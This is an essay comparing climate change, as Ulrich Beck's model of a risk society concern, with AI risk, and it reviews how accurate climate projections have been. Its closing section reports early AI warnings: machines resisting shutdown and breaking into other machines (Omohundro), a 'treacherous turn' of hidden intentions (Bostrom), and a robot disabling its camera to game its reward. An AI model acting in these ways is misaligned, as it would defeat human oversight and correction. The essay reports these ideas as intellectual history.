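# Climate change as the model of a risk society concern, and how far AI risk resembles it

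## What is a risk society, and why is climate change the standard example?

A risk society is a society increasingly occupied with dangers produced by its own industry and science. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) introduced the term in a 1986 book, published in English in 1992 as *Risk Society*. The German edition sold some 60,000 copies within five years, which *Considering Risk*, by Burgess, Wardman and Mythen, calls unprecedented for a work of social science other than a textbook. Earlier societies mostly feared dangers from outside, such as storms and failed harvests. Beck argued that the worst dangers now come from inside, as unwanted results of things modern societies do well. His first examples were nuclear power and the chemical industry. Climate change has since become the standard example because it is an unintended result of burning coal, oil and gas for ordinary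 and useful purposes, scientists had to detect it with instruments, and no single culprit caused it.

A comparable worry has grown up around artificial intelligence, mainly general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. People might misuse such systems, for instance to attack computer networks or develop weapons. Developers also train a model on data and rewards rather than programming its behaviour line by line, and it may end up pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend, which is called misalignment. If a misaligned system were capable and autonomous enough, people might no longer be able to direct, constrain or stop it reliably. Specialists call this loss of control, and in the gravest scenarios it is permanent or ends in human extinction. Those who take these scenarios seriously often say that the danger is of the same kind as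 climate change.

### Risk as anticipated catastrophe

Beck (1986) argues in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of his book, that industrial societies fought over the distribution of wealth. As scarcity eases in rich countries, he says, this conflict overlaps with a second one over who bears the hazards of producing the wealth. Beck dated the start of this transition in West Germany to the early 1970s at the latest, and thought it was far from complete.

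The newer hazards are harder to perceive than the old ones. Beck relates that sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century choked on the sewage fumes before they could drown. People can't smell radioactivity, or pesticide residues in breast milk. Such hazards need what he called the "sensory organs" of science, meaning theories, experiments and measuring instruments, before anyone can treat them as hazards. Someone must also give a causal explanation that links the measurement to industry, and a standard by which the result counts as harm. Pesticide residues directly connect a woman nursing her baby in suburban Munich to the makers of agricultural chemicals, though neither would know it without a laboratory.

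Beck's model case in 1986 was radioactivity. He mentioned climate only in passing in that chapter, remarking that dramatizing the climatic consequences of other fuels makes nuclear energy look less risky. Twenty years later, in *Living in the world risk society*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Beck (2006) called the debate about climate change "the perfect example" of dangers that arise from what people do not know they do not know. The story he told to illustrate this is mostly about ozone depletion. In 1974 the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed that CFCs, coolants discovered some forty-five years earlier, destroy the ozone layer, and Beck moved from there to global warming as if the two were one problem. CFCs do contribute to both, but carbon dioxide fits the story of an unsuspected side effect less well, because scientists had calculated its warming effect long before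 the warming was large.

A better reason for climate change's place in the theory is that it brought floods and storms into it. Uwe Lübken notes in the collection *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011) that natural disasters played no part in Beck's 1986 book. People had long regarded them as acts of God, outside society, but a flood can now be a sign of what industry has done to the atmosphere.

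In the lecture, Beck also distinguished risk from catastrophe, a distinction his whole theory depends on. He defined risk as the anticipation of catastrophe. Once the catastrophe happens, it is no longer a risk, and people begin to anticipate the next attack or the next flood. He concluded that it makes no difference to the sociologist whether modern life is objectively safer than life in the past, because people who expect disaster feel compelled to act.

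### The three features of global risks

Beck gave global risks three features, which he named de-localization, incalculableness and non-compensatibility. They fit climate change unevenly, and AI unevenly in different places.

De-localization means that causes and consequences do not stay in one place. Beck divided it into space, time and society. He used climate change as the example for space, because carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it comes from. His example for time was nuclear waste, but much of the carbon dioxide now in the air will also stay there for centuries. His example for society was financial crises, in which the chains of effect are too long for anyone to assign causes with confidence. Climate change presents the same difficulty because billions of people burn fossil fuels. AI fits the spatial part well. A company can train a model in one country and sell access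 to it everywhere, and anyone can copy a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public. AI fits the time part less well. A flaw in a model may have no effect until circumstances trigger it, but AI has no equivalent of a gas that keeps warming the Earth after emissions stop. Causes can be hard to assign in AI too, since a harm may pass through a developer, a business customer and a user before it reaches a victim, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

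Beck used "incalculableness" to mean that nobody can attach a reliable probability to the consequences. He drew on the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability for matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead. Beck added that people also disagree about values, so agreed facts would not settle what counts as an acceptable danger. The word fits climate change, his own perfect example, only with heavy qualification, since physicists do calculate, within a range, how much warming follows from a given amount of carbon dioxide. It fits advanced AI much better. There is no record of past catastrophes from which to take a frequency, and no agreed theory from which to derive one, so a stated probability of AI catastrophe is somebody's judgement. If anything, this closer fit counts against the AI warnings, because climate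 science owes much of its credibility to calculations that later measurements could check.

Non-compensatibility, the third feature, means that money cannot make up for the harm. Industrial societies learned to live with accidents because insurers and courts could compensate for the losses. Following the French writer François Ewald, Beck argued that compensation no longer works once the harm is irreversible, and that precaution takes its place. His example in 1986 was the nuclear power station, which he said no private insurer would cover. Climate change causes both kinds of harm: an insurer can pay for a flooded house, but no payment can restore an island lost to the sea. The gap between the two kinds is wider for AI. A company can compensate a customer for faulty advice or a leaked database, but human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Non-compensatibility therefore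 applies to the worst-case scenarios about AI and little to its ordinary harms.

Beck argued that trial and error stops working where harm is irreversible, so one cannot permit just a little nuclear energy and see how it goes. AI developers work by trial and error, releasing a model, watching what happens and correcting it. Something like ordinary product regulation may be enough if people will still be able to correct the first serious failure, but anyone who doubts this has a reason to want AI development itself slowed or stopped.

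Beck was clear that precaution is not safe either. When nobody knows the risk, acting and waiting are both decisions made in ignorance, and politicians find that failing to act does them more political damage than overreacting. His chief example was the Iraq War, which governments fought at least partly to prevent terrorists from obtaining weapons whose existence they could not establish. In AI policy, the same predicament is called the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on AI risk before the evidence is clear and waiting until it may be too late.

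### How a risk society concern differs from a moral panic

Calling a public fear a "moral panic" is a ready way to dismiss it, and David Garland observes that applying the label to social reactions has become an essential move in public conversation about social problems and risks. Sociologists use the term more exactly, for a sudden, short-lived and disproportionate public alarm, usually aimed at a group cast as deviant. *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm* (Hier, 2002) traces this meaning to Stanley Cohen's 1972 study of the alarm over mods and rockers, two British youth groups of the 1960s. Cohen called the scapegoat a "folk devil", onto which people project anxieties that have other sources.

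The sociologist Sheldon Ungar contrasted this pattern with Beck's in a 2001 paper. He argued that moral panics come from the top down and fix blame on a folk devil, while concern in a risk society tends to come from the grassroots and blame moves among institutions like a roulette ball. *Taxonomies of anxiety* (Cavanagh, 2007) describes his argument in detail. The table combines his contrast with Cohen's and Beck's descriptions.

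| | Moral panic | Risk society concern |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Sudden; often fades, though some panics leave new laws behind | Long; the feared event lies in the future |
| Who raises it | Officials, police, press and moral campaigners | Citizens' and interest groups (Ungar), once science has made the danger visible (Beck) |
| Who takes the blame | A folk devil, often a weak group | Companies, agencies and governments, which pass the blame around |
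| What is at stake | Moral values and social order | Health, the environment, sometimes survival |

Climate change fits mostly in the right-hand column. So does concern about advanced AI, which has lasted for years, focuses on companies and centres on physical safety. Both fit less well in the row on who raises the alarm. Scientists raised it about climate change. Researchers and writers raised it about AI, and were later joined by heads of the companies that build the systems, who are powerful people. Ungar's criterion, applied strictly, would push both concerns towards moral panic, which suggests that it works poorly for dangers that only specialists can see. Ungar later applied the vocabulary of folk devils to climate change in *The Artful Creation of Global Moral Panic* (2011).

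Cavanagh doubts that moral panics and risk society concerns are separate types. She tested Ungar's scheme on British press coverage of the Internet between 1995 and 2000 and found both patterns in the same stories. Newspapers had an obvious folk devil, the paedophile in the chatroom, but they also blamed service providers and governments. Journalists and police led the early coverage, and pressure groups and technical experts joined later. She concludes that moral panic and risk are ways of framing an anxiety, so the same fear can take either form. If she is right, finding some moral panic in the coverage of AI would not show that the concern as a whole is a moral panic.

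Calling concern about AI a moral panic is also difficult to justify because a panic is usually defined as concern that exceeds the real danger. Ungar thought this test could not be applied to risks, because the feared event has not happened and there is nothing to measure the fear against. That seems too strong for climate change, since some of the predicted effects have already occurred, but it is closer to the truth for loss of control over AI. A critic who calls this concern a panic is therefore claiming that the danger is small, and has to argue for that from facts about AI, because the sociology of moral panics cannot establish it.

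### Unequal harm and the power to define it

"Poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", Beck wrote in 1986. He meant that hazards sooner or later reach the people who produce and profit from them, which he called the boomerang effect. Pesticides exported to poor countries, for example, come back to rich ones in fruit, cocoa beans and tea. The historian Lawrence Culver, in Culver and colleagues, objects that climate change fits this picture badly. Bavaria is already planning for changes in snowmelt and river flow with money that Bangladesh does not have, and some small island states may disappear. Culver thinks the Cold War fits Beck's definitions better, since a nuclear exchange could have obliterated everyone at any moment. He also doubts that people today are more aware of risk than the generation that practised "duck and cover" drills. *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?* argues more broadly that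 danger has not become democratic, because underlying patterns of social reproduction have stayed fairly constant.

The objection is stronger against the slogan than against the theory. In the same 1986 chapter, Beck wrote that wealth accumulates at the top and risks at the bottom, and he dwelt on the gas leak in the Indian city of Bhopal. By 2006 he was calling it the first law of world risk society that "catastrophic risk follows the poor". Still, Culver's alternative is useful for thinking about AI. If a loss of control ended in extinction, it would spare nobody, rich or poor, and in that respect it would resemble nuclear war more than climate change. Beck also noted in 1986 that a nuclear apocalypse leaves no tangible traces before it happens, while the ecological crisis already shows in the soil and in the accounts of farmers. Part of the argument over AI is about whether present misbehaviour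 by AI systems is an early trace of the feared catastrophe or a different and lesser problem.

Beck argued that defining a risk is a "power game". He compared what he called relations of definition with Marx's relations of production: some people have far more capacity than others to say what counts as a danger, and they can enlarge the risks of others while shrinking their own. In one of his examples, a West German council of environmental experts reported in 1985 that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous on average, and in the next sentence that children living near industrial sources sometimes had dangerous concentrations. Beck compared this to saying that two men have had an apple each on average when one of them ate both.

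The companies that build the leading AI systems also employ many of the people best able to test them, and they decide how much access outsiders get. That gives them a large share of the power of definition, which they could use to play down a danger or to exaggerate a remote one so that a present one looks small. Risk researchers are open to suspicion too. The geographer Heike Egner points out in the Munich collection that they gain funding and importance from finding risks. She asked Beck whether we live in a risky world mainly because he had invented the notion of one. After a long pause, he agreed, at least in part.

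### Beck's own comparison of digital and climate risk

Beck said little about AI itself. One sentence of the 2006 lecture names it, alongside genetic modification and communications technology, as something that undermines the state's monopoly of force and opens the way to an "individualization of war", which is a worry about misuse. He compared digital technology with climate change more fully after Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's surveillance programmes in 2013. In *The Digital Freedom Risk*, he added the loss of freedom through digital surveillance to his list of global risks. Jan Andre Lee Ludvigsen (2026), in *Towards a Beckian Approach to Social Movements*, reports that Beck's last book treated intensified surveillance as a new epoch of the risk society.

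Beck thought surveillance resembled climate change politically, because nation states cannot deal with either problem alone and no existing international body could enforce a remedy. Surveillance is worse in this respect, because the democratic state, which should protect citizens' rights, is one of those doing the watching. The two also differ in how people learn of the danger. Climate change brings floods and disease, but "the violation of our freedom does not hurt". Perfect surveillance would be a catastrophe that nobody noticed, and the public learned of the danger only because one insider spoke. Beck therefore thought awareness of this risk was the most fragile of all. In an interview, EUROPP's *Five minutes with Ulrich Beck* (2014), he warned that people might not recognise a global state of surveillance until it was too late.

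His essay was about control by states and companies, not machines that escape control, so it is not an endorsement of today's AI warnings. But its point about perception also applies to AI. A person can be satisfied with a misaligned system as long as it performs well, and much of what outsiders know about how the leading models work and fail comes from the people who make them.

### Three uses of the analogy

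Someone who says AI risk is like climate change may be describing how society reacts to it, arguing that fears about AI are justified, or proposing that governments copy an institution created for climate change. These are separate claims, and evidence for one rarely supports the others.

The analogy between AI risk and climate change works fairly well as sociological description. AI risk is man-made, and it takes experts to make the danger visible. It is also largely de-localized, and the harm in its worst cases could not be compensated for. It differs from climate change in its timing and in its small number of producers, but these differences would not trouble a sociologist much.

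Beck's theory gives no reason to believe other warnings of the same type just because the warnings about the climate were sound. Beck wrote in 1986 that the social effect of risk definitions does not depend on their scientific validity, and his own examples include both a false alarm and a justified one. The Iraq War was meant to keep weapons from terrorists, but the weapons turned out not to exist. When BSE, or mad cow disease, spread through British herds, the government tended to reject the possibility that it could affect humans, and, as Burgess and colleagues recall, the government was wrong. Both alarms fit the pattern of a risk society concern, and people had to examine weapons sites and cattle to learn which was well founded. For climate change, the evidence is a physical mechanism and a record of predictions, and AI risk would need its own evidence of comparable strength.

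The institutional use is more modest, and in some ways easier to defend. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate research since 1988. Two newer efforts attempt something similar for AI. The International AI Safety Report is an expert review commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UN General Assembly also created a scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025. A government can want such a review without believing the worst forecasts, since it may learn that they are wrong. But the reviewers need a body of research to work on. Climate scientists had about a century of physics and a lengthening temperature record when the IPCC began.

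## What did climate scientists predict, and how much of it has happened?

In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published the first calculation of how far the Earth's surface would warm if the air held more carbon dioxide. Later scientists predicted that the gas would build up and that the surface would warm at a certain rate while the upper atmosphere cooled. They made most of these predictions years or decades before anyone could check them, and most have come true. Forecasts that a particular disaster would happen by a particular year have been much less accurate.

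### The first calculations

Arrhenius was trying to explain the ice ages. Physicists already knew from John Tyndall's laboratory work around 1860 that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb infrared radiation, through which warm objects lose heat. Arrhenius estimated the strength of this absorption from measurements of infrared radiation from the Moon, then calculated by hand how changes in carbon dioxide would affect the temperature at each latitude. He found that doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the surface by 5 to 6 °C. Scientists now call the eventual warming from a doubling the climate sensitivity, and their best estimate is about 3 °C, so Arrhenius was right that the surface would warm but his figure was nearly twice too large. He was much further off on timing, as he expected a doubling to take thousands of years at the rate people burned coal in the 1890s. He also thought a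 warmer climate would be welcome.

His compatriot Knut Ångström soon raised an objection that seemed decisive. In 1900 he reported a laboratory test in which infrared radiation passed through a tube of carbon dioxide. Changing the amount of gas made little difference to how much radiation got through. This suggested that the carbon dioxide already in the air blocks nearly all the radiation it can, so adding more should do nothing. Most physicists accepted this argument for decades.

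The English steam engineer Guy Callendar revived the idea in 1938 and was the first to compare calculated warming with measured warming. He calculated that the carbon dioxide added to the air by burning fuel should be warming the world by 0.003 °C a year. Weather stations had recorded warming of 0.005 °C a year over the previous half-century. His calculation explained only about three-fifths of the measured warming, and he persuaded few meteorologists.

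Global temperatures then stayed level or fell slightly from about 1940 until the 1970s, while people burned more fuel than ever. Callendar died in 1964, before the warming resumed. Part of the reason for the pause was sulphur pollution, which reflects sunlight. In the climate simulations that Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature*, growing sulphur pollution helps to explain why the lower atmosphere hardly warmed between 1950 and 1974.

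### How carbon dioxide warms the surface

In the 1950s, the physicist Gilbert Plass and others showed that Ångström's tube was a poor model of the atmosphere. Sunlight passes through the air fairly easily and warms the ground and the sea, which give off infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs part of this radiation, most strongly at wavelengths around 15 micrometres, and passes energy to the surrounding air. That air also radiates, both upwards and downwards. The atmosphere therefore absorbs and emits radiation repeatedly as the energy moves up, until it reaches a height where the air above is thin enough for radiation to escape to space.

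Adding carbon dioxide raises that height. Air in the lower atmosphere gets colder with height, and colder air gives off less radiation, so the Earth loses less heat to space than it receives from the Sun. This happens even though the air near the ground was already opaque at these wavelengths. Scientists call the change in the energy balance radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre (W/m²). The surface and lower atmosphere warm until the outgoing radiation matches the incoming sunlight again.

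The warming also sets off changes that add to it. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting snow uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Changes in clouds could add to the warming or reduce it, and they are the main reason nobody knows the climate sensitivity exactly.

For carbon dioxide, Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published a simple approximation in 1998 that is still in wide use:

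ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

Here ΔF is the forcing, C₀ is the concentration at the start, C is the concentration now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, every doubling adds the same forcing, 5.35 × ln 2 or about 3.7 W/m², whether the concentration goes from 280 to 560 parts per million (ppm) or from 560 to 1,120.

Before industrialisation the air held about 280 ppm of carbon dioxide. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the global average for 2025 as 425.6 ppm. The ratio of the two is 1.52, and multiplying its natural logarithm, 0.419, by 5.35 gives a forcing of 2.24 W/m². If 3.7 W/m² eventually causes 3 °C of warming, each watt per square metre causes about 0.81 °C, so carbon dioxide at the 2025 level would eventually cause about 1.8 °C. A sensitivity of 1.5 °C would make this 0.9 °C, and a sensitivity of 4.5 °C would make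 it 2.7 °C, so the temperature is less certain than the forcing. Forster and colleagues put the forcing from carbon dioxide a little higher, at 2.37 W/m², using a newer method that also counts rapid adjustments in the atmosphere.

Measured warming was about 1.4 °C in 2025. This need not equal 1.8 °C, because carbon dioxide is only one of several things people have changed. Forster and colleagues estimate the forcings in 2025, relative to 1750, as follows.

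| Cause | Forcing (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 2.37 |
| Methane | 0.57 |
| Nitrous oxide | 0.23 |
| CFCs and other halogenated gases | 0.41 |
| Ozone | 0.48 |
| Aerosols (fine particles, many from burning fuel) | −0.96 |
| Other human effects combined | about 0 |
| Total | 3.10 |

Aerosols cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds, offsetting part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Falling sulphur emissions have weakened this effect and added about 0.1 W/m² to the total since 2020.

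The ocean also delays the warming by taking up about nine-tenths of the surplus heat. Until it has warmed, the Earth will keep absorbing more energy than it loses. Forster and colleagues estimate that this surplus averaged 1.12 W/m² from 2013 to 2025. Subtracting it from the total of 3.10 W/m² leaves roughly 2 W/m² to which the surface has already responded. At 0.81 °C per W/m², that comes to about 1.6 °C, compared with their own estimate of 1.37 °C for human-caused warming in 2025. The difference is small given that the aerosol figure alone could lie anywhere between −0.40 and −1.58 W/m².

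### Keeling's measurements and the first models

Callendar had relied on scattered measurements of carbon dioxide, and many scientists assumed that the oceans would absorb most of what people emitted. Charles David Keeling, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, settled the question with measurements he began in March 1958 on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The series is now the longest record of direct measurements of the gas in the atmosphere, according to *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6*, from the US agency NOAA. The level was under 320 ppm in April 1958, according to Scientific American (2026), and reached 432 ppm in May 2026, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026).

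The rise in carbon dioxide is now so regular that the British Met Office forecasts it. Betts, Jones and colleagues, in *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, predicted an average of 429.4 ppm for the year, give or take 0.6. Chemists could also trace the extra carbon to coal and oil, which are so old that they have lost their radioactive carbon-14. Burning them lowers the share of carbon-14 in the air, and Hans Suess found this decline in tree rings in the 1950s.

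In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated how extra carbon dioxide would change temperatures at different heights in the atmosphere. They treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column representing the global average, and doubled its carbon dioxide twice, from 150 to 300 ppm and then to 600. The second doubling warmed the surface by a little over 2 °C. Both doublings warmed the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and cooled the stratosphere above it, with the cooling growing stronger with height. Nobody at the time had measurements that could show whether this was happening.

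In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney to review the subject. The panel compared the models of Manabe's group with those of James Hansen's group at NASA and looked for any neglected process that might make the warming negligible. It found none, and put the climate sensitivity near 3 °C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The foreword warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late. This was the evidence dilemma, decades before anyone applied the phrase to AI. The panel's estimate has held up well. The IPCC still gave the same range in 2013, and when it narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4 °C in 2021, it kept 3 °C as the best estimate. But after four decades of far more powerful computers, climate sensitivity, the most important number in the subject, is still uncertain by more than a degree.

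Hansen and six colleagues made more specific predictions in 1981, when the warming since the 1970s was still small. They wrote that warming from carbon dioxide should stand out from natural variation by the end of the 20th century, and that the Northwest Passage through the Canadian Arctic might open in the 21st. The passage became fully navigable in 2007, for the first time since satellite records began. Scientists at Exxon were privately making similar temperature projections around the same time as Hansen's group.

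Hansen became famous in June 1988, when he told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun and that he could link it to the greenhouse effect with high confidence. His team published its next predictions that year, using three scenarios. Emissions grew quickly in Scenario A and fell drastically in Scenario C. Hansen thought Scenario B, the middle one, was perhaps the most plausible.

### How accurate the old projections were

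A modern climate model can reproduce the warming of the twentieth century, but this is weak evidence that the model is right, because its makers already knew those temperatures when they adjusted it. A projection published in 1975 is a fairer test. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues collected every paper they could find from before the early 1990s that gave both a future temperature curve and the carbon dioxide levels it was based on. They found eleven papers with fourteen projections, and added one projection from each of the first three IPCC reports. They compared all seventeen with five sets of temperature records, from the year of publication to 2017 or the end of the projection.

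They tested the projections in two ways. First, they compared the predicted rate of warming with the recorded rate. Ten of the seventeen projections were consistent with the records, four predicted too much warming, and three predicted too little.

The second test compared the warming per unit of forcing in each projection with what actually occurred. Modellers have to guess how much gas people will emit, and even a correct model of the atmosphere will give the wrong temperature if emissions turn out differently. Fourteen of the seventeen projections were consistent with observations, and three, including Hansen's Scenario C, failed.

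Critics of climate models have emphasized Hansen's Scenario B, which projected about 54 per cent too much warming. Part of the error came from assuming that forcing would grow 27 per cent faster than it did, mainly because the scenario overestimated methane and halogenated gases such as CFCs. Allowing for that, the model still warmed roughly a fifth too much for each unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the test. The projection did well as a test of the physics, but a government that had used it in 1988 to plan for the temperature of 2017 would have planned for too much warming. Hansen's best projection, a scenario from his 1981 paper, had the highest score of the seventeen projections tested, at 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

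Some of the other successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere responds to forcing immediately, which ignores how slowly the ocean warms and makes the projected warming too fast. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which makes it too slow, and the two errors partly cancelled. The test is also easy to pass when the uncertainty is large, as it is for the projection from the IPCC's 2001 report, which could be compared with only sixteen years of observations.

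S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider received the worst score. Their 1971 paper greatly underestimated the effect of carbon dioxide. They also calculated that a fourfold rise in aerosols might bring on an ice age. Schneider later explained why the carbon dioxide estimate was too low and became a prominent voice on global warming.

Despite these flaws, the oldest projections are the strongest evidence in the study. In the early 1970s, temperature records suggested that the world had been cooling for some decades, and anyone who extended that trend would have predicted more cooling. The modellers predicted warming because the physics required it. By the 1990s the warming was clear enough that extending the trend would have worked fairly well, so the accuracy of later projections is weaker evidence.

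### The cooling upper atmosphere

Warming could match the predictions and still have another cause, such as a brighter Sun or natural drift in the climate. In work called attribution, scientists look for a pattern that only one cause would produce. Manabe and Wetherald had supplied such a pattern in 1967. Carbon dioxide warms the troposphere but cools the stratosphere, because the extra gas in the thin upper air radiates more heat to space than it traps. A brighter Sun would be expected to warm both the troposphere and the upper stratosphere.

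Early tests stopped about 25 km up, where damage to the ozone layer and its later recovery also changed the temperature. This made the effect of carbon dioxide hard to pick out, as UCLA's *Stratospheric cooling* explains. Santer and colleagues extended the test to about 50 km, using satellite measurements of six layers of the atmosphere from 1986 to 2022. They took the expected pattern, called a fingerprint, from 32 simulations with nine climate models. To estimate how much the climate varies on its own, they used 4,050 simulated years with no disturbance from people, the Sun or volcanoes. They then measured how strongly the real atmosphere had moved towards the fingerprint, and divided the result by the standard deviation, roughly the typical size, of the movements that occurred by chance in those simulated years.

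A ratio above 3 would make chance an unlikely explanation. In the troposphere alone the ratio was between 4.6 and 6.6, depending on the satellite dataset, and with all six layers it was between 37 and 39. The middle and upper stratosphere had cooled by 1 to 2 °C while the troposphere warmed. For chance to explain these results, the stratosphere's natural variability would have to be more than ten times what the models simulate, and Santer and colleagues found no sign of such an error.

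The result has two weak points. The models simulated significantly more stratospheric cooling than the satellites show, probably in part because of errors in the input forcings. Also, only one research group supplies the upper-stratosphere data in the form the test needs, so the datasets are less independent than they look. Neither problem comes close to turning the observed cooling into the warming that a solar explanation would need.

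### Temperatures in 2025 and 2026

Forster and colleagues put the global temperature at 1.39 °C above the 1850 to 1900 average in 2025 and 1.51 °C above it in 2024. That average is the usual stand-in for the pre-industrial climate. Single years vary, so the ten-year average is more informative. For 2016 to 2025 it was 1.26 °C above the 1850 to 1900 level, and they attribute 1.24 °C of that to human activity. They estimate that human activity is now warming the planet by 0.27 °C per decade.

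The year 2026 has been hotter than 2025, partly because of a very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that releases ocean heat into the air. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) puts the average for January to September at about 1.47 °C in its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). On 3 November, Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, projected about 1.52 °C for the full year and a 67 per cent chance of a new record. He put the chance of a record in ERA5, a European dataset, below 20 per cent.

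November then averaged 2.05 °C in the same dataset, beating the previous record by 0.27 °C. It was the first month above 2 °C since the series began in 1940. By 2 December, when Hausfather (2026) published *The first month above 2C*, 2026 was level with 2024 in ERA5. The odds for a single year had changed sharply within a few weeks, although the same science had correctly predicted the trend over half a century. The Paris Agreement's 2 °C limit refers to long-term warming, which Hausfather puts at between 1.4 and 1.5 °C, so one month above 2 °C does not mean the world has passed it. Other datasets may also show November slightly below 2 °C.

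### Which claims the record supports

The core claims of a warning are the few it depends on, as distinct from its worst-case scenarios. For climate change, they are that the Earth is warming, that people are the main cause, and that the warming is about as large as the models projected, allowing for errors of a fifth or more. The temperature record confirms the first claim, the carbon-14 evidence and the cooling stratosphere confirm the second, and comparing old projections with measured warming confirms the third. Someone who cites the success of climate science to make another warning more believable can cite it for claims of this kind, which were about what instruments would measure and could have turned out wrong.

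Many of the consequences have also begun to appear. According to Forster and colleagues, the number of marine heatwave days has more than tripled since 1991. The Earth's energy imbalance has grown faster than scientists expected, with a jump in 2023 and 2024 that they are still trying to explain. Underestimates like this matter as much as overestimates, because if models err in both directions, their errors are no reason to expect less danger than they predict.

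The evidence is much poorer for tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. The best-known candidate is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards and helps keep Europe mild. Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, had thirteen climate scientists write a review of its stability, and chose the subject because observations, models and traces of past climates conflict. They call carbon dioxide levels and radiative forcing "verification-rich", since scientists can check them repeatedly, and tipping points "verification-poor". Scientists can weigh the evidence on such questions and state a judgement, but they can't test it by repeated experiment, and they have no record of earlier predictions to show that their judgements are reliable.

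Some people have nevertheless predicted disasters for specific dates. In 2007 the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski projected that the Arctic Ocean could be free of summer ice by 2013, and in 2012 Peter Wadhams, a sea-ice specialist at Cambridge, expected this by 2015 or 2016. The ice has shrunk a great deal since 1979 but has not disappeared, and Hausfather reports that the 2026 minimum only tied for the tenth lowest on record. The IPCC made a similar error in its 2007 report, which said that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. It withdrew the claim in 2010. In 2004 the British newspaper *The Observer* reported that Britain would have a "Siberian" climate by 2020, based on a study for the Pentagon that described a deliberately extreme case.

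These forecasts failed for different reasons. Maslowski and Wadhams relied too much on a few years of rapid melting, the IPCC's glacier date came from a poor source, and the newspaper presented a scenario as a prediction. None of them followed from the greenhouse calculation, which gives no date for the loss of any glacier or ice sheet. Their failure is therefore not evidence against the core claims, nor is the success of those claims evidence that the next dated forecast of collapse will be right.

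The likelihood that climate change will destroy civilisation is even more uncertain. It depends partly on how much the Earth warms, which physicists can estimate, but also on harvests, migration, wars and the competence of governments, for which there is no equation like the one for carbon dioxide. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers have neglected such outcomes and should study them because they can't be ruled out. That is a good argument for research and can justify precaution, but it doesn't show how likely those outcomes are. This is much like the situation Beck described, in which people must make decisions about a catastrophe whose probability nobody can calculate.

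## What did AI researchers warn about, and how much of it has happened?

The first warnings about AI came around 1950, before AI existed, from mathematicians who had only slow, room-sized computers and tried to reason about what far better machines would do. Unlike Arrhenius on the climate, they gave no figure that anyone could later check against measurements. But they and their successors described particular kinds of behaviour, and engineers have since seen several of these in working systems. The catastrophe described in the gravest warnings has not happened.

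### The warnings from 1951 to 2016

In a 1951 talk called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that machines able to learn from experience would soon outstrip human abilities. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He did not say when or how this would happen.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, worried instead that a fast machine might do damage before a slow human could intervene. Writing in *Science* in 1960, he pointed out that a draughts-playing program had already learned to beat its programmer. He argued that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A machine built to win a war game on points, for instance, might do so while sacrificing everything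 its owners wanted to protect. A machine that was fast and had the wrong goal could be dangerous even if it wasn't cleverer than people in general.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual tasks could design an even better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. That machine could then design a better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first of these machines would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

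Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, explained in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) why a machine with a harmless goal might still be dangerous. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources. Omohundro therefore predicted that even a chess-playing robot, built without special precautions, would resist being switched off and "will try to break into other machines". The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom built on these ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and would have reason to acquire power whatever that goal was. He also predicted a "treacherous turn", in which the system would hide its intentions and cooperate while it was weak, then strike "without warning or provocation" once it was strong enough.

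*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by six researchers from Google, OpenAI and two American universities, covered a much less dramatic subject, accidents with ordinary machine learning. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own camera. The researchers thought people could discuss such problems productively without bringing in extreme scenarios.

### One concern or several?

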